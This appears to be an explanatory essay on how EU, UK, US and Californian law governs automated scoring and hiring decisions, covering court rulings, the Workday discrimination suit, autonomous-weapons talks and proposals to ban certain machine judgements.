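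Article 22 seems easy to avoid if one company produces the score and another makes the decision. When someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated their score, SCHUFA gave them the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, a rejected borrower could be left without an explanation, because the lender that owed her one would not know how the agency had produced the score, and the agency would have no duty to tell her.

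The ruling concerned credit, but similar reasoning could apply to a vendor that ranks job applicants. Whether it does would depend on how much the manager relies on the ranking, and the court set no threshold for that reliance. Her acceptance rate alone is not enough to measure it.

A mobile phone company refused someone in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated them a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the agency has to explain, in a form the person can understand, which of their data it used and how it used that data to reach the result (case C-203/22).

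Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if the warehouse gives speed and training equal weight, applicant 7 beats applicant 4 by 7.5 to 7. The employer could tell applicant 4 that one more mark for training would have given her the same score as applicant 7. She could then check whether her training record deserved a 5, and contest it if two of her trainees were missing from the count.

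From the explanation, she could learn which standard the warehouse applied and find mistakes in how it did so, but not whether training should count for half. The ruling does not require the warehouse to show that its standard is good.

The court also dealt with trade secrets differently from Smith. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. In Houston, SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not dismiss teachers based on them.

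### What the newer rules ask of people

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before anybody complains about a decision. It classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or assesses students' learning or people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for their own automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The employer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

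The AI Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and vendors must state in their instructions what that level is and how they measured it. This is system-level validation, which comes closer than the GDPR does to Huq's idea of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. But the Act cannot supply the missing standard for what makes a good supervisor.

None of these duties applies to recruitment yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027.

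In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a looser rule. Organisations may now automate most kinds of significant decision, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

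"Meaningful" rules out a person who approves everything without reading it, much as Article 36's premise rules out an operator who just presses a button. But the Act leaves the details to guidance and possible further regulations. It does not specify how long a manager must spend on an application, or whether she must form her own view before seeing the ranking.

California's privacy rules are more specific and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, businesses must give people notice, explain on request how the technology reached its result and, in many cases, let them opt out.

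An employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer one if it uses a tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This second exception depends on whether the tool works, a question Robbins thinks nobody can answer for an evaluative machine. An employer relying on this exception would need to define "works" and would presumably need evidence such as a validity study.

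Separate Californian rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. In September 2026 the state added a law against firing people on the basis of AI alone. Such a ban protects employees rather than applicants, and how much it protects them depends on how much a manager has to contribute before a firing no longer counts as based on AI alone.

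The rules differ in whether they require an output that someone can check, a person who can override it, or a person who sets the criteria:

| Rule | Checkable output | Person who can override | Person who sets the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process, as applied in Houston | Yes, for the calculation | A hearing, which is not enough if the score cannot be checked | No |
| GDPR, with the two EU rulings | Partly, through an explanation of how the data produced the result | Usually, on request | No |
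| EU AI Act | On average, by a measure the vendor states | Yes | Only in part, because the vendor must document what the system optimises |
| UK Act of 2025 | Partly, through information about the decision | Yes, on request | No |
| California's privacy rules | Partly, through an explanation, and the tool must work if the employer uses the hiring exception | Only if the employer chooses human involvement or a human appeal | No |
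| California's ban on AI-only firing | Not through the ban itself | Someone must take part in the decision | Not through the ban itself |

The last column is nearly empty because few of these rules require people to choose the criteria, although the strongest arguments for leaving evaluation to people are arguments for human choice of criteria. An employer could comply with most of the rules while using a vendor's default criteria for a good supervisor, provided that a trained person could overrule the results. The AI Act comes closest to requiring human choice, because vendors have to document what their systems optimise and must therefore find out what that is. But the employer does not have to agree with that objective or choose a different one.

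Human involvement can also reduce an applicant's rights. If a tool rejects applicant 4 without human review, the GDPR and the British and Californian rules give her some combination of notice, explanation and appeal. If a manager reviews the ranking and confirms it, most of these protections may no longer apply, because the decision is not solely automated. This makes sense if the manager judged the application himself. If he followed the tool without much thought, applicant 4 gets neither a considered human judgement nor the rights meant to make up for its absence. SCHUFA reduces this problem in the EU, but to use it, applicant 4 would have to find out how much the manager relied on the ranking.

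### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case on hiring software concerns alleged discrimination rather than whether the software picked the best applicants. Derek Mobley says employers using software from Workday, which sells human resources systems, rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and three other named plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology considers only qualifications.

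The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, under which a selection method can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody meant it to. Suppose a tool advances 20% of applicants under 40 and 12% of those over 40. A court can see this gap without knowing who would have done the job best. The gap doesn't prove that the tool is at fault, since the groups might differ in relevant experience. But in a case about race or sex, the defendant then has to show that the selection method is related to the job, which makes validity studies important.

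Workday is a vendor, not the employer, so the plaintiffs also had to explain why it should be liable. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that they call it an "agent" of the employers, and that the court let the case go ahead in July 2024. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim. It treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy that affected all of them.

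More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify a class action, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge, Rita Lin, to break up the age group. It argues that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's claim that "there is no evidence" its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. As of December 2026, Lin has not ruled on either request, and a hearing on both is set for 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

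Workday also points out that, by the plaintiffs' own account, the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features rejected them or never replied, and so did nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most job applications fail anyway. A feature that cut someone's chance of an interview from 10% to 5% would do serious harm, but she would mostly be rejected with or without it. Comparing how often similar applicants advanced with and without the feature would be much more informative. But according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not even include applicants' ages.

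The law on disparate impact is also unsettled. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, and that two federal appeal courts have taken that view. President Trump directed federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. This leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits like the one against Workday. There have been few such lawsuits, and a Reuters report, translated in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, cites experts who suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used AI.

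### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules specifically for them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will instead have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

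Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a measure.

Existing law still applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Meeting these duties requires both descriptive and evaluative judgements. Whether someone is carrying a rifle is descriptive, but whether the expected civilian deaths are disproportionate to the military advantage is evaluative. Counting the dead afterwards doesn't settle the evaluative question, because an investigator still has to decide how many deaths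 would have been too many.

Some proposed rules avoid the need to check individual verdicts. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Engineers can at least partly test whether a weapon behaves predictably, and its design determines whether it targets people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Governments would then have to agree on what meaningful control requires, for example whether tracking and tracing are enough.

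### Prohibiting some machine judgements

Some lawyers want to ban certain machine judgements in civilian life, as campaigners want to ban certain weapons. In *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, Albert and Brown (2024) propose bans for the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules, with human oversight, for the rest. A machine crosses their threshold (*iudex* is Latin for "judge") when it learns to make judgements that its creators did not program or intend. The warehouse tool that learned from past hiring decisions could cross it, but the formula that uses weights set by the employer would not.

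They think existing law deals badly with such machines. Criminal law and much of the law on compensation depend on intent, which a machine doesn't have, and its creators can't intend a judgement they didn't foresee. Making creators liable for everything would discourage useful inventions. Disclosing how a machine works doesn't make it respect social norms, and detailed rules tend to address harms that have already happened rather than new ones.

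They would ban drones that kill targets no human has identified, and government use of facial recognition to identify criminals. Facial recognition makes more mistakes about minorities, and a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Employment and credit would come under the risk-based rules.

Robbins's objection does not apply to facial recognition, because a match is a descriptive output. Albert and Brown would ban facial recognition in policing because of what can happen before anyone checks the match. They would regulate a tool that ranks job applicants, which Robbins would prohibit. All three would object to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill.

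If facial recognition made almost no mistakes for any group, Albert and Brown's main argument against it would weaken. But Robbins's argument against ranking tools doesn't depend on an error rate, because he thinks nobody can establish one.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some machine judgements, mostly based on how people use them. Its restrictions on facial recognition are narrower than Albert and Brown suggest when they cite the Act as an example of a ban in criminal matters. It mainly stops the police from identifying people in public places in real time, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons. The Act also prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. It allows other evaluative scores, including credit scores. Most software that infers emotions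 at work or in schools is banned too. Software meant to judge an applicant's trustworthiness from their face might escape this ban because trustworthiness is not an emotion, although it is at least as hard to verify.

For machine judgements that remain legal, Albert and Brown want a person to act as the machine's "conscience" and prevent results that break laws or social norms. They consider a right to challenge decisions insufficient, because some people harmed by a machine cannot use it, such as a pedestrian whom a driverless car has killed. They also acknowledge that an overseer may have too little control over a system to be fairly accountable for it. (Albert is the chief privacy officer of ADP, a payroll and human resources company, though the article gives the authors' personal views.)

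This kind of conscience works best when a single output is plainly wrong. It is less reliable against a bias that shows only across many decisions, as in the experiment where participants could give good reasons for each shortlist while following racially biased advice. Albert and Brown accept that overseers may sometimes review only a sample of decisions afterwards, if the results are reversible, and cite credit as an example. A lender that finds it wrongly refused someone can still offer her the loan. But the warehouse has only one post to fill, so if a reviewer decides a month later that applicant 4 should have come first, someone else will already have the job.
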